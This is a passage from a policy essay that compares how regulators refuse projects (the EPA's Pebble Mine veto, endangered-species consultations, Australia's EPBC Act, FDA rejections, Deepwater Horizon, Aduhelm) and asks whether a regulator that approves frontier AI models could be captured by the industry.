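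That appeals ruling is unusual because most challenges to a regulator concern something it did, while here a project's opponents made the EPA justify its decision not to use its power. They could do so only because EPA staff had formally started the process by publishing a proposal in 2014, and the agency's regulations limited how it could withdraw that proposal.

The veto led to new lawsuits. Alaska tried to sue directly in the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case in January 2024. The state then asked another federal court for $700 billion in compensation for minerals that nobody could now mine. Northern Dynasty sued to overturn the veto and to get compensation, and two Alaska Native village corporations argued that section 404(c) unconstitutionally gives Congress's lawmaking power to the EPA.

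### The 2026 defence and the ruling

In a July 2025 court filing (*Status Report and Request to Extend Abeyance in Part*), the government agreed to argue the case on its merits instead of giving up the veto, while leaving room for further talks with the company. The company had reason to hope the government would give up the veto because President Trump had returned to office promising to expand mining and drilling in Alaska.

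On 17 February 2026 the Justice Department filed a 100-page defence of the Biden-era veto of Alaska's Pebble Mine, calling the fishery "unrivaled in North America", according to E&E News' *The rare issue uniting Trump and green groups*. The mining company called the defence "surprisingly short-sighted", Outdoor Life's *Trump Administration Defends the Pebble Mine Veto* reports. At a hearing on 25 June, EPA lawyer Laura Brown argued that courts should respect the agency's expert judgment even after recent Supreme Court rulings had weakened the Clean Water Act and the powers of agencies (Willson, 2026, *Trump defends Biden's Alaska mine veto in court*). The administration may have been protecting its own record, since the Army Corps of Engineers had denied the mine a permit during Trump's first term.

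Judge Sharon Gleason upheld the veto on 1 December 2026, accepting three of the EPA's four findings of unacceptable damage. According to KNBA's *Federal judge upholds EPA's extraordinary ban of Pebble Mine in Alaska* (2026), these were the permanent loss of 8.5 miles of salmon streams, the loss of other streams that support them, and changes to 29 more miles of salmon streams. She rejected the finding about wetlands because the Supreme Court, a few months after the veto, had sharply narrowed which wetlands the Act protects. The veto survived because the EPA had stated that each kind of damage would be unacceptable by itself. If the agency had relied on the four findings together, losing one might have sent the whole decision back.

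Gleason also ruled on how certain the EPA had to be. The statute allows a veto if the discharge "will have" an unacceptable effect. In Northern Dynasty Minerals' *Alaska Court Decides Pebble Veto Case* (2026), the company complains that she let the agency treat "will" as "reasonably likely". That reading matters to any regulator that has to predict harm, because regulators can rarely prove that a mine or an AI model will cause damage before it operates. The company is considering an appeal and a redesigned mine. The parties have three weeks to file more arguments about the wetlands and alternative mine plans.

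### Whether the EPA must count the cost

The mine's backers also argued that the EPA had failed to consider what a veto would cost. Section 404(c) lists what the agency protects and does not mention costs. But the word "unacceptable" could imply weighing losses against gains, since people often accept a loss for a large enough gain.

In 1989 the EPA vetoed a reservoir that James City County, Virginia, wanted to build at Ware Creek for its water supply. A court sent the decision back, and in 1992 the EPA vetoed the reservoir again, on environmental grounds alone. An appeals court upheld the second veto in 1993, ruling that the agency did not have to weigh the county's need for water.

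The argument for counting costs grew stronger in 2015, when the Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. EPA*, an air pollution case, that the agency had acted unreasonably by ignoring them. In 2016 Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, used similar reasoning to argue that the veto of the West Virginia coal mine should be struck down. His two colleagues on the panel did not decide the point because they thought the company had raised it too late. In the Pebble case, the EPA protected itself by publishing a cost analysis while maintaining that it had no duty to consider costs. The costs argument did not defeat that veto before Judge Gleason.

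Both sides have a fair point. If officials had to weigh a project's revenue against its damage, a profitable enough mine could pass no matter how many salmon streams it destroyed, and Alaska's $700 billion claim suggests how large that revenue could be. If officials may ignore revenue, they can block a very valuable project to prevent a modest loss, with no legal reason to ask whether the trade is worthwhile. Drug law deals with this by comparing a product's benefits and risks for the same patients. That comparison is harder when, as at Bristol Bay, one group would get the profits and another would lose the fish.

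### Congress narrows the power

Business groups have objected for years that the EPA could veto a project before its developer applied for a permit or after the Corps had approved it. In December 2025 the House voted 221 to 205 for the PERMIT Act, which would have ended both practices (Beveridge & Diamond's *House Approves Sweeping Clean Water Act Reforms*). The Senate did not take it up, but the same limit reappeared in a much larger law on permits for energy and infrastructure, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA).

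BAAJA passed the Senate by 62 votes to 33 and the House by 249 to 176, with support from 46 House Democrats (Mother Jones, *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill*, 2026). President Trump signed it on 3 December 2026, two days after the Pebble ruling. The law lets the EPA use section 404(c) only between the day a developer submits a complete application and the day the Corps issues the permit (Foley & Lardner, *Congress Passes BAAJA*, 2026). The EPA could no longer repeat its 2014 proposal on Pebble, which came before any application, or its veto of the West Virginia mine, which came four years after the permit.

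The case for the change is strongest for late vetoes, because a company that has a permit borrows money and hires people relying on it. It is weaker for early vetoes, because a company that learns a site is off limits before it applies saves the cost of designing a project there. Northern Dynasty would still say, as it did in 2014, that an agency cannot fairly judge a mine before anyone has proposed one.

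The law also makes approvals harder to undo. According to National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA*, federal agencies generally cannot revoke or reopen the permits of a private project that has all its approvals, with six exceptions that include fraud, a serious breach of the permit, and new evidence of urgent and substantial harm. The agency has to prove that an exception applies, and if it acted in bad faith, it must pay the company 25% to 50% of what the company had spent on development and construction. Officials who might once have approved a doubtful project and monitored it now have less room to correct a mistake. That could make them more careful before they approve a project, but new deadlines give them less time to review it.

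### Endangered species: two findings in 88,290 cases

Under section 7 of the US Endangered Species Act, a federal agency must ensure that anything it builds, funds or permits is not likely to jeopardise the survival of a protected species or ruin its critical habitat. For most land and freshwater species, the agency consults the Fish and Wildlife Service. If the Service agrees at an early, informal stage that harm is unlikely, the consultation ends. Otherwise, its biologists write a formal opinion. If they find that the project is likely to jeopardise the species, they must propose a version that avoids this, if one exists.

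The US Fish and Wildlife Service recorded 88,290 consultations under the Endangered Species Act from January 2008 to April 2015 and found jeopardy in two, according to *Data Contradict Common Perceptions About a Controversial Provision of the US Endangered Species Act* (2015) by Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li, then at the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife. No project was stopped or extensively altered because of such a finding. The Service handled 81,461 of the consultations informally, in a median of 13 days, and 6,829 formally, in a median of 62. The paper used these records to test a claim often made by politicians and developers, that consultation is a major obstacle to building.

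Malcom and Li's count is unusually complete, but it covers only one of the two responsible agencies. The other, the National Marine Fisheries Service, which looks after salmon and most marine species, has found jeopardy more readily, for example in cases about pesticides and California's water pumps. Jeopardy findings were also more common in the past. A World Wildlife Fund study counted several hundred from 1987 to 1992, and around 50 projects that did not go ahead. The decline is consistent with the Fish and Wildlife Service becoming timid, but also with developers learning what its biologists will ask for.

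A later case shows how a serious objection can go uncounted. In April 2021 the Fish and Wildlife Service released a draft opinion that the insecticide malathion was likely to jeopardise 78 species. The manufacturers then agreed to new limits on where and when people could spray it. In its final opinion, in early 2022, the Service found no jeopardy to any species. Environmental groups doubted that farmers would follow the new instructions, a well-placed concern because the finding depends on farmers doing so.

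The Service also judges each project against the current condition of the species, so it can approve many small losses one by one. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2009 that the Service had no systematic way of tracking the total harm it had authorised for most species. This makes the low refusal rate and the speed of the reviews less reassuring. BAAJA will make the reviews faster. Hunton's *Top Ten Things to Know About BAAJA* describes a 100-day limit for a final opinion, and a right for applicants to sue if a review runs past 145 days without their consent. Most formal reviews in Malcom and Li's data already met that limit, so it will mainly affect the slow cases, which probably include the most dangerous projects.

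### Australia's refusals, and the projects nobody referred

Australia's Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act (EPBC Act) took effect in 2000. A developer must refer a project to the federal environment minister if it is likely to have a significant impact on, for example, a threatened species or a World Heritage site. The minister decides whether the project needs approval and, if so, whether to grant it. Approvals usually have conditions.

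In the Act's first 20 years, ministers refused 22 of about 6,500 referred projects, or 0.3%. Most of those projects did not need approval, and the refusal rate among projects that reached a final decision was probably around 2%.

A developer can also withdraw a plan before the final decision. Walker Corporation wanted to build 3,600 homes and a marina at Toondah Harbour in Queensland, partly on a wetland protected by international treaty. In April 2024 the environment minister, Tanya Plibersek, announced that she intended to refuse the plan. The company then withdrew it, so one of the best-known cases under the Act is not formally a refusal.

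The larger gap is that developers never referred most clearing to the minister, so the refusal rate covers only a small part of the habitat loss. Michelle Ward and colleagues, in *Lots of Loss with Little Scrutiny* (2019), compared satellite records of land clearing with maps of threatened species' habitat and the list of referrals. Between 2000 and 2017, landowners and companies cleared about 7.7 million hectares of potential habitat, and more than 93% of it was never referred. Some of that clearing was probably lawful, because the Act exempted certain farming and logging, and because the maps show where species might live rather than where they certainly do.

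An independent review by Graeme Samuel, a former head of the competition regulator, concluded in 2020 that the Act was ineffective and called for binding national standards. In November 2025, Parliament passed a reform that provides for such standards, creates a national environmental regulator, and narrows the exemptions for clearing and logging. Previously, the minister weighed environmental damage against economic and social matters with few fixed limits. The reform defines "unacceptable impacts" that should lead to refusal, although a minister can still approve a project in the national interest. The new regulator was due to start work in July 2026, so its record can't yet be compared with the old one.

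### Drug applications

Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA studied all 302 applications for entirely new drugs that companies first submitted to the agency between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved 151 of them, or half, at the first attempt. It approved another 71 after companies corrected and resubmitted them, with a median delay of 435 days. The other 80, about 26%, had not been approved when the study ended.

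The refusal rate is 50% or 26%, depending on which of these outcomes counts as a refusal. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, and companies drop most of the others before applying for approval, so these applications had already survived a harsher selection.

When the FDA rejects a drug application, it sends a complete response letter that lists the faults and lets the company try again. This probably helps explain why the agency sends so many. An official can ask for a better trial or a clearer choice of dose without being sure that the drug will never work. Lykos got such a letter for its MDMA treatment. The EPA's veto of the Pebble mine, by contrast, closes a site indefinitely, and the agency needed thousands of pages and several years to defend it. Regulators might use an AI statute much more if it let them refuse a plan for now and list what is missing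 than if it offered only a permanent ban.

For most of its history the FDA kept these letters secret and left companies to describe them. Peter Lurie and colleagues compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. For 11 letters, the company had announced nothing. Seven letters reported more deaths among patients taking the drug, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned this. The FDA published more than 200 past letters in July 2025 and has published more since, so outsiders can now see some of its reasons for refusal.

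### A thousand projects and two regulators

The table puts the figures together, with the EPA's new-chemicals programme from the section on deadlines.

| Decision | Cases | Refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA wetland veto, 1987–2018 | about 2.4 million activities | 8 | 0.0003% |
| Fish and Wildlife Service finding of jeopardy, 2008–2015 | 88,290 consultations | 2 | 0.002% |
| Australian minister's refusal, first 20 years | about 6,500 referrals | 22 | 0.3% |
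| EPA order blocking a new chemical, 2016–2025 | 2,267 completed cases | 23 | 1% |
| FDA rejection at first attempt, applications from 2000–2012 | 302 applications | 151 | 50% |

It is tempting to rank the regulators from lax to strict. A simple example shows why that would be a mistake.

Suppose companies are considering 1,000 projects, and 100 of them would fail the legal test if someone examined them properly. In one country, the regulator is known to be strict. The companies behind 70 of the bad projects never file, and those behind another 25 change their plans until they pass. The companies behind the last five misjudge the regulator, file anyway and are refused. The regulator has therefore refused five of the 930 plans it received, or 0.54%.

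In another country the regulator is weak, and companies file all 1,000 projects, including the 100 bad ones. The regulator refuses five that are too bad to ignore and approves the other 95, so its refusal rate is 0.5%.

The two regulators had similar refusal rates, but one approved no bad projects, while about one in ten of the other's approvals was a mistake (95 of 995).

The refusal rate also doesn't show whether a regulator is too strict. Suppose the strict regulator is so slow and unpredictable that companies also give up on 200 good projects. It now receives 730 plans and refuses five, or 0.68%. The rate has barely changed, even though the public has lost the benefit of those projects.

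### What would tell them apart

Withdrawals are the easiest evidence to collect. Companies withdrew about 20 new chemicals for each one that the EPA blocked between 2016 and 2025, so counting only refusals would give a poor idea of the review's effect. But companies also withdraw because they run out of money or the market changes. A useful record would include the date of each withdrawal and whether it followed a warning from staff, as it did at Toondah Harbour. It would still omit the 70 projects that companies abandoned before filing. To find those, a researcher would need to examine companies' internal decisions or enquiries that never became applications.

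Changes to plans are better evidence than refusal rates, provided someone keeps the early versions. A researcher could compare a company's first proposal to officials with the plan the regulator approved, and ask independent experts whether the differences reduced the danger. Counting conditions is not enough, because a developer that expects to bargain can add an outrageous feature to its first plan and give it up later, and a regulator can attach conditions that it never enforces. Australia's national auditor found in 2020 that 79% of the approvals it examined contained conditions that broke the department's own guidance or had administrative errors.

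The most direct evidence is what happens after approval. In the example, an outside team could pick 50 approved projects at random and examine each one thoroughly. It would find no bad projects under the strict regulator and about five on average under the weak one, where the chance of finding none is below 1%. Checking a sample takes far less work than repeating every review, but it is difficult where harm takes decades to appear, as with some chemicals, or where no single project causes it, as with nitrogen on Dutch heaths.

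AI is better suited than most fields to checks on past approvals, because evaluators can run a released model again. Each year, a government could have a separate team attack the safeguards of a sample of approved models and publish how many should not have passed. Without a check like this, the public figures on refusals would be of little use.

### Why officials hold back without being captured

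Regulators sometimes refuse rarely because they have come to serve the industry. Several more ordinary reasons produce the same result.

By the time of the review, the developer has often spent heavily. Northern Dynasty had been exploring Pebble for well over a decade when it applied. When the Supreme Court enforced the Endangered Species Act against the Tellico Dam in Tennessee in 1978, the dam was almost complete and had cost more than $100 million. Congress exempted it the following year. Officials know that refusing a nearly finished project will look wasteful, even though the money is gone whatever they decide. The problem would be acute for frontier AI, because training is most of the expense and comes before there is a model to test. That is a good argument for the early authorisation that *Certified Safe* proposes.

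It is also easy to see who made a refusal and who lost by it. The Pebble veto led to three lawsuits against the EPA in Alaska, an attempt to bring a case before the Supreme Court and a claim for $700 billion. If the EPA had let the mine go ahead and the salmon had declined 20 years later, people would have argued about whether the cause was the mine, the ocean or overfishing, and the officials responsible would have retired. Officials are therefore more exposed when they refuse than when they approve, and this affects honest and independent officials as much as any others.

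Approving a project with conditions is easier for nearly everyone than refusing it. The developer gets its permit, the official can point to a safeguard, and both are less likely to end up in court. Under the Endangered Species Act, biologists must look for such a compromise before a finding of jeopardy to a species can stop a project. This is often what a good regulator should do, because a safer project is better than no project. Conditions fail when they depend on someone's future behaviour and nobody checks. A promise to monitor an AI model after release would be a condition of this kind.

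Refusing takes more work than approving. An official can often justify an approval with standard conditions and a short document, but must expect a well-funded company to challenge every finding behind a refusal. Australia's auditor found that officials made only 5% of key decisions under the EPBC Act on time in 2018–19, down from 60% four years earlier. An office that far behind can handle very few contested refusals, however many bad plans it receives. The EPA's wetlands staff handled 14 refusals in half a century, and the most recent is still in court.

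## How a regulator comes to serve the industry it reviews

An agency that refuses almost nothing may just be timid or short of staff. Calling it captured is a more serious charge, because it means the agency has come to work for the companies it regulates. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist behind the studies of FDA deadlines, and his Harvard colleague David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people make this charge far too easily.

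Under their standard of proof, anyone alleging capture must say what the public interest required, in terms that others could disprove. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Motive alone is not enough, just as a son's bitter argument with his father days before the father's murder gives police a reason to investigate him but is not enough to convict him.

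Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard will miss some real cases of capture. They accept this partly because people who allege capture often go on to demand that the agency be abolished. They call capture "strong" only if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regulator, and "weak" if the agency still does more good than harm, which they suspect is the usual situation. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced.

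### A few big winners and many small losers

The best-known theory of capture comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil, which he estimated cost consumers $5 billion a year or more. That was about $25 for each American at the time, too little for most people to organise over, while each oil company had a great deal to gain. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that small groups can act together more easily than large ones.

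Stigler also tested the theory on truck weights. By the early 1930s every state limited them, and railways wanted the limits low because trucks were taking their short-haul freight. He predicted looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where railways mostly carried freight over long distances that trucks couldn't yet manage, and where the roads were good. Data from 48 states fitted all three predictions, and the three factors together explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana favored the railways more openly, allowing 14,000 pounds of cargo on a truck that served one railway station but only 7,000 on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the trains.

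Carpenter and Moss object that Stigler inferred a law's purpose from who benefited. Almost any rule benefits someone, so a researcher who looks for a beneficiary will find one. The Texas limit is better evidence than the 48-state comparison because it is hard to think of another reason for the limit.

### Facts, jobs and fees

A regulator also depends on companies for facts. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that officials who know they lack expertise turn to people who have it, and in AI most of those people work for the dominant companies. In 2006 Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared more than 30 federal rules with almost 1,700 public comments on the drafts. Agencies tended to change their rules as businesses asked, but not as other commenters asked. Businesses may have sent better evidence, but that is also a form of influence that poorer groups can't match. Boeing's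 handling of the 737 MAX was worse because its staff hid facts that the FAA needed.

The prospect of a job in the industry can also sway regulators. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and that those patents were of lower quality. But officials can also impress a future employer by being tough. A 2015 study of Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers, led by Ed deHaan, found that those who later joined firms defending clients against the agency had generally been more aggressive in their cases. The risk of favouritism seems greatest where an official can do a favour quietly, as a patent examiner can.

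Industry fees cover roughly two thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. In the 2026 fiscal year, a company paid about $4.7 million to file a new drug application with clinical data. A company pays the same whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it can't take its application to a competing U.S. regulator, as a device maker in Europe can choose another notified body, so the fee doesn't buy approval. But the fees do give the industry a say in how the FDA works, because every five years the two sides negotiate the review targets that come with the money. The drug-deadline studies suggest, with considerable uncertainty, that those targets have let some bad drugs through.

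### Seeing things the industry's way

Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook even if nobody offers them anything. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney, soon to be US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that such a body would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things" as it got older, and that meanwhile it satisfied the public's demand for supervision.

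Scholars have quoted that letter for decades as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected. They think "cultural capture", a term from the law professor James Kwak, is a real possibility, but they require the same standard of proof for it as for bribery. That standard is hard to meet because shared assumptions leave few documents.

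### A regulator with a reputation to protect

Carpenter's own history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), instead explains the agency's behavior by its concern for its reputation. FDA officials know that their authority depends on what doctors, scientists, patients, Congress and drug companies think of the agency. Its standing rose sharply after 1962, when the public learned that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up thalidomide while the drug was causing severe birth defects abroad. An official who remembers that will be slow to approve a doubtful drug, even from a friendly company.

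This theory makes some of the same predictions as Stigler's. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) models a regulator that cares about its reputation and learns about products as it reviews them. In the model, the first company into a market gets a quicker answer than later ones, even if the later products are better, because once patients have one treatment there is less pressure to approve another. A critic who saw only the approval times might conclude that the agency was protecting the established company.

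Concern for its reputation does not always make an agency strict, because officials can damage their standing by refusing a drug that desperate people want. Carpenter has found that the FDA approves drugs faster for diseases with well-funded patient groups and more press coverage.

### Rules that keep rivals out

Stigler thought every industry with enough political power would try to control the entry of new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new long-distance carrier since its creation in 1938. More than 5,000 applications for interstate trucking certificates arrived each year, yet the number of licensed truckers kept falling.

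An approval rule can favour large companies even if it protects the public. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that large drug companies bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators do. Suppose an AI review costs every applicant $20 million. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company earning $20 billion a year and 40% for one earning $50 million.

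Whether AI companies want such a barrier is less clear. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, and critics accused him of trying to shut out competitors. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. The cost of training frontier models already keeps most rivals out. The barrier would matter more for smaller companies that adapt other companies' models, if the law required them to file plans too.

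### The Macondo well

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while finishing BP's Macondo well. Eleven people died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, had approved BP's exploration plan the year before.

Congress gave the MMS at most 30 days to rule on such a plan. A full environmental impact statement needs a published draft, a period for public comment and a final version, which could not be done in that time. The MMS instead used a "categorical exclusion", a finding made in advance that a class of decisions normally does no significant harm and needs no individual study. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar told senators after the spill that the deadline was part of the reason for this, in testimony quoted by the blog emptywheel.

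The exclusions dated from the 1980s. Companies had drilled about 330 wells in more than 1,000 feet of water by 1986, and 3,754 by 2010. The exclusion for exploration plans did not cover "relatively untested deepwater" or unusual technology, but MMS staff evidently did not think either applied to Macondo, which was under almost 5,000 feet of water.

The Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the White House, examined the paperwork in its *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010). MMS reviewers had checked the site for features such as shipwrecks and marine sanctuaries. They wrote nothing about a spill there because earlier studies of the wider region had covered spills. Those studies estimated a 69% to 86% chance of at least one spill of 1,000 barrels or more over the 40-year life of the leasing programme in that part of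 the Gulf, and predicted that oil from deep water would do little damage by the time it reached shore.

In its plan, BP gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day and claimed it could handle 300,000. MMS staff compared the two numbers, but neither appeared in the agency's environmental documents. The well leaked at roughly a third of BP's worst case, and stopping the leak took 87 days. BP's response plan for the region also listed walruses, which don't live there, among the local wildlife.

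In a 2000 study, the MMS warned that stopping a deepwater blowout could take up to 120 days, and recommended more research. The officials who signed off on the study decided that none of the missing information was critical enough to delay drilling. By April 2010, the MMS was approving changes to the Macondo drilling permit on the day BP asked for them, the last time five days before the explosion.

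The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Obama appointed, reported in January 2011 that the disaster was preventable. It blamed mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, and complacency in both industry and government. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the commission also found that the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which both collected the government's oil revenue and policed safety, had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation. *Changing Direction*, a law journal article on the aftermath, reports that the Interior Department's inspector general found that the MMS relied on the industry's judgment about which safeguards to write into its rules.

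Many commentators called the Minerals Management Service (MMS) a textbook case of capture, citing inspector general's reports that its staff took gifts from oil companies and had sex with oil company employees. The political scientist Christopher Carrigan disagrees. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), he argued that this misconduct was largely in the revenue unit, far from the safety offices in location and function. Congress had also spent years questioning the MMS about revenue and hardly at all about safety. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan describes a political mood in which "drill, baby, drill" was a popular chant. On this view, the MMS gave elected politicians what they wanted.

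Carrigan is right that the worst scandal did not involve safety inspectors, but a 2010 report did concern inspectors at an office in Lake Charles, Louisiana. One had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it. A different office, in New Orleans, handled Macondo.

There is better evidence of deliberate industry pressure. BP and other companies opposed a 2009 proposal to make safety management programmes compulsory, and the rule became final only after the spill. Eleven days before the explosion, according to The Washington Post, BP was lobbying the White House to widen the use of categorical exclusions. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this pressure makes a fair case for weak or corrosive capture of the safety rules, but it doesn't explain the Macondo approval. The 30-day limit came from Congress, and the Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill*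 found that the MMS seems to have followed its normal procedure. An honest official with that deadline and those exclusions could well have approved the plan too.

### Aduhelm

Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen, clears clumps of the protein amyloid from the brain. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. With more data, one trial showed that patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit. Around 40% of patients on the high dose had swelling or bleeding in the brain, usually without symptoms.

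FDA staff worked unusually closely with Biogen to interpret the trial results, and the two wrote a joint briefing document for the agency's outside advisers. The FDA's statistical reviewer dissented. In November 2020 the advisers voted on whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, none yes, and one was uncertain.

The FDA approved Aduhelm anyway on 7 June 2021, through accelerated approval. This route lets a drug onto the market because it changes something "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, in this case amyloid, while the company runs another trial. FDA officials had told the advisers that they were not relying on amyloid in this way, so the advisers never voted on the argument the FDA used to approve the drug. Three advisers resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year.

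In December 2022, two House committees reported on an 18-month investigation into the FDA's review of Biogen's drug. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the agency and the company in the year from July 2019, and found 66 more calls and emails that the FDA had not properly recorded. The FDA had reviewed the drug under its ordinary standard for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval after considering the change for about three weeks. Biogen estimated in internal documents that the drug might bring in as much as $18 billion a year.

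The losses were spread thinly, as Stigler would have expected. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its monthly premium for outpatient care by $21.60 for 2022, and officials attributed about half of the increase to the possible cost of Aduhelm. But Medicare acted on behalf of those who would pay. In April 2022 it limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and sales collapsed. Biogen dropped the drug in 2024.

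The FDA replied that its staff had based their decision on the science and that talking often to companies is part of their job. Frequent contact is reasonable, because a reviewer who never speaks to a developer will miss things. Writing the advisers' briefing with the company is harder to defend, since the advisers were there to give a second opinion.

Patients lobbied intensely for approval, as did Biogen. The Alzheimer's Association campaigned for it, and no new treatment for the disease had reached the market since 2003. Carpenter's theory of reputation can therefore explain the decision about as well as capture can. The amyloid argument wasn't foolish either, since a later amyloid drug, Leqembi, slowed decline by 27% in a proper trial. The House findings establish that Biogen pushed hard and that FDA staff bent their own procedures, but not that Biogen's pressure changed the outcome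 more than the patients' pressure or the reviewers' own hopes did. Billy Dunn, the FDA official who led the work with Biogen, left in 2023 and joined the board of another company developing Alzheimer's drugs. That kind of move makes people suspicious, but it is weak evidence of capture.

### What AI companies do to influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). None of the experts then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems and solutions officials discuss, as an important channel of influence. They named ordinary advocacy in 13 interviews, the influence of industry money on academics in 10, companies' control of information about their own systems in nine, and donations and gifts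 in only four.

Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one of them said the idea "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs billions. Most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. The sample is small, and it predates nearly all the laws and orders of the past two years.

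Interviewees also gave specific examples. Cédric O, a former French minister, helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have helped it. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. One interviewee complained that companies like to move an argument into technical detail, where they have all the statistics and their critics lose.

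Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed in the newer *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026). They identify 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms and want governments to treat the problem as an emergency. The most common kinds were attempts to shape the debate and contentious readings of existing law, for example on copyright and privacy. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* adds that the examples include political donations and retaliation against whistleblowers and lawmakers. But the count includes both successful and failed pressure, and Carpenter and Moss would ask which of the 249 instances changed a policy, and whether the change was for the worse.

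AI companies' political spending has grown. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $1.8 million in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's from $0.7 million to a little over $3 million. Meta, which also lobbies on many other issues, spent about $26 million. Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want stronger safety rules. The New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

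Lobbying on this scale can still fail. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws that much of the industry wanted. The RAISE Act is a better candidate for capture, because its ban on dangerous releases was removed after technology companies lobbied against it. That meets two parts of Carpenter and Moss's standard fairly well, but whether the change went against the public interest is disputed. Anyone who thinks a ban on "unreasonable" models was unworkable will see the final law as an improvement that companies happened to favour.

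### Would officials who approve AI be captured?

Opponents of mandatory approval expect politicians to be as much of a problem as companies. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that a government that can block a company's revenue can demand anything. It might require a safeguard against cyberweapons this year, and a later administration might require the company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. His example is China, where a light registration scheme turned into a licence that depends partly on ideology. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that AI threatens teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, who could all press a central regulator to keep it out of their work.

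Those warnings are serious, but the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models happened without any approval statute. A month earlier, Loesel had recommended that companies keep sharing models voluntarily with CAISI, which Anthropic was already doing. Londoño also expects an approval agency to be captured and politicised, but concluded after the shutdown that Congress should create a statutory regime limited to significant risks, with published reasons and a right of appeal.

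Supporters of binding rules reply that the companies are already writing the rules. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders asking for standards set by "the government, not AI companies". They want independent audits to be compulsory, because companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary. Several of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had the same concern about safety policies such as Anthropic's, which can become the template for regulation before officials propose an alternative. California's SB 53 largely works that way, since it holds each large developer to a framework that the developer wrote.

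If capture means that the industry's preferences displace the public's, leaving the rules to the industry does not avoid it. A regulator that companies sometimes influence could still be better than none, a case Carpenter and Moss call weak capture. Politicisation is a stronger argument against the power to refuse plans than capture is, because a company can decline to follow a voluntary rule but has to obey a refusal, even from an official with a grudge.

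Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government and civil society, non-industry funding for AI research, and stricter ethics and disclosure rules. The Aduhelm case suggests some narrower rules for an AI regulator. Staff could log every contact with a developer and publish the log with the decision. Outside advisers could get a briefing written without the developer's involvement and vote on the legal ground the agency intends to use. Fees could pay for reviewers without letting developers negotiate how fast the reviewers work.

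After the Macondo blowout, the Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service so that officials who sold leases and collected royalties no longer policed safety. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation sits in the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American business grow. Congress could give a refusal power to an agency that has no duty to promote the industry, but that agency would have fewer allies when a president or a large company objected to one of its decisions.

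## How courts and politicians overturn or prevent a refusal

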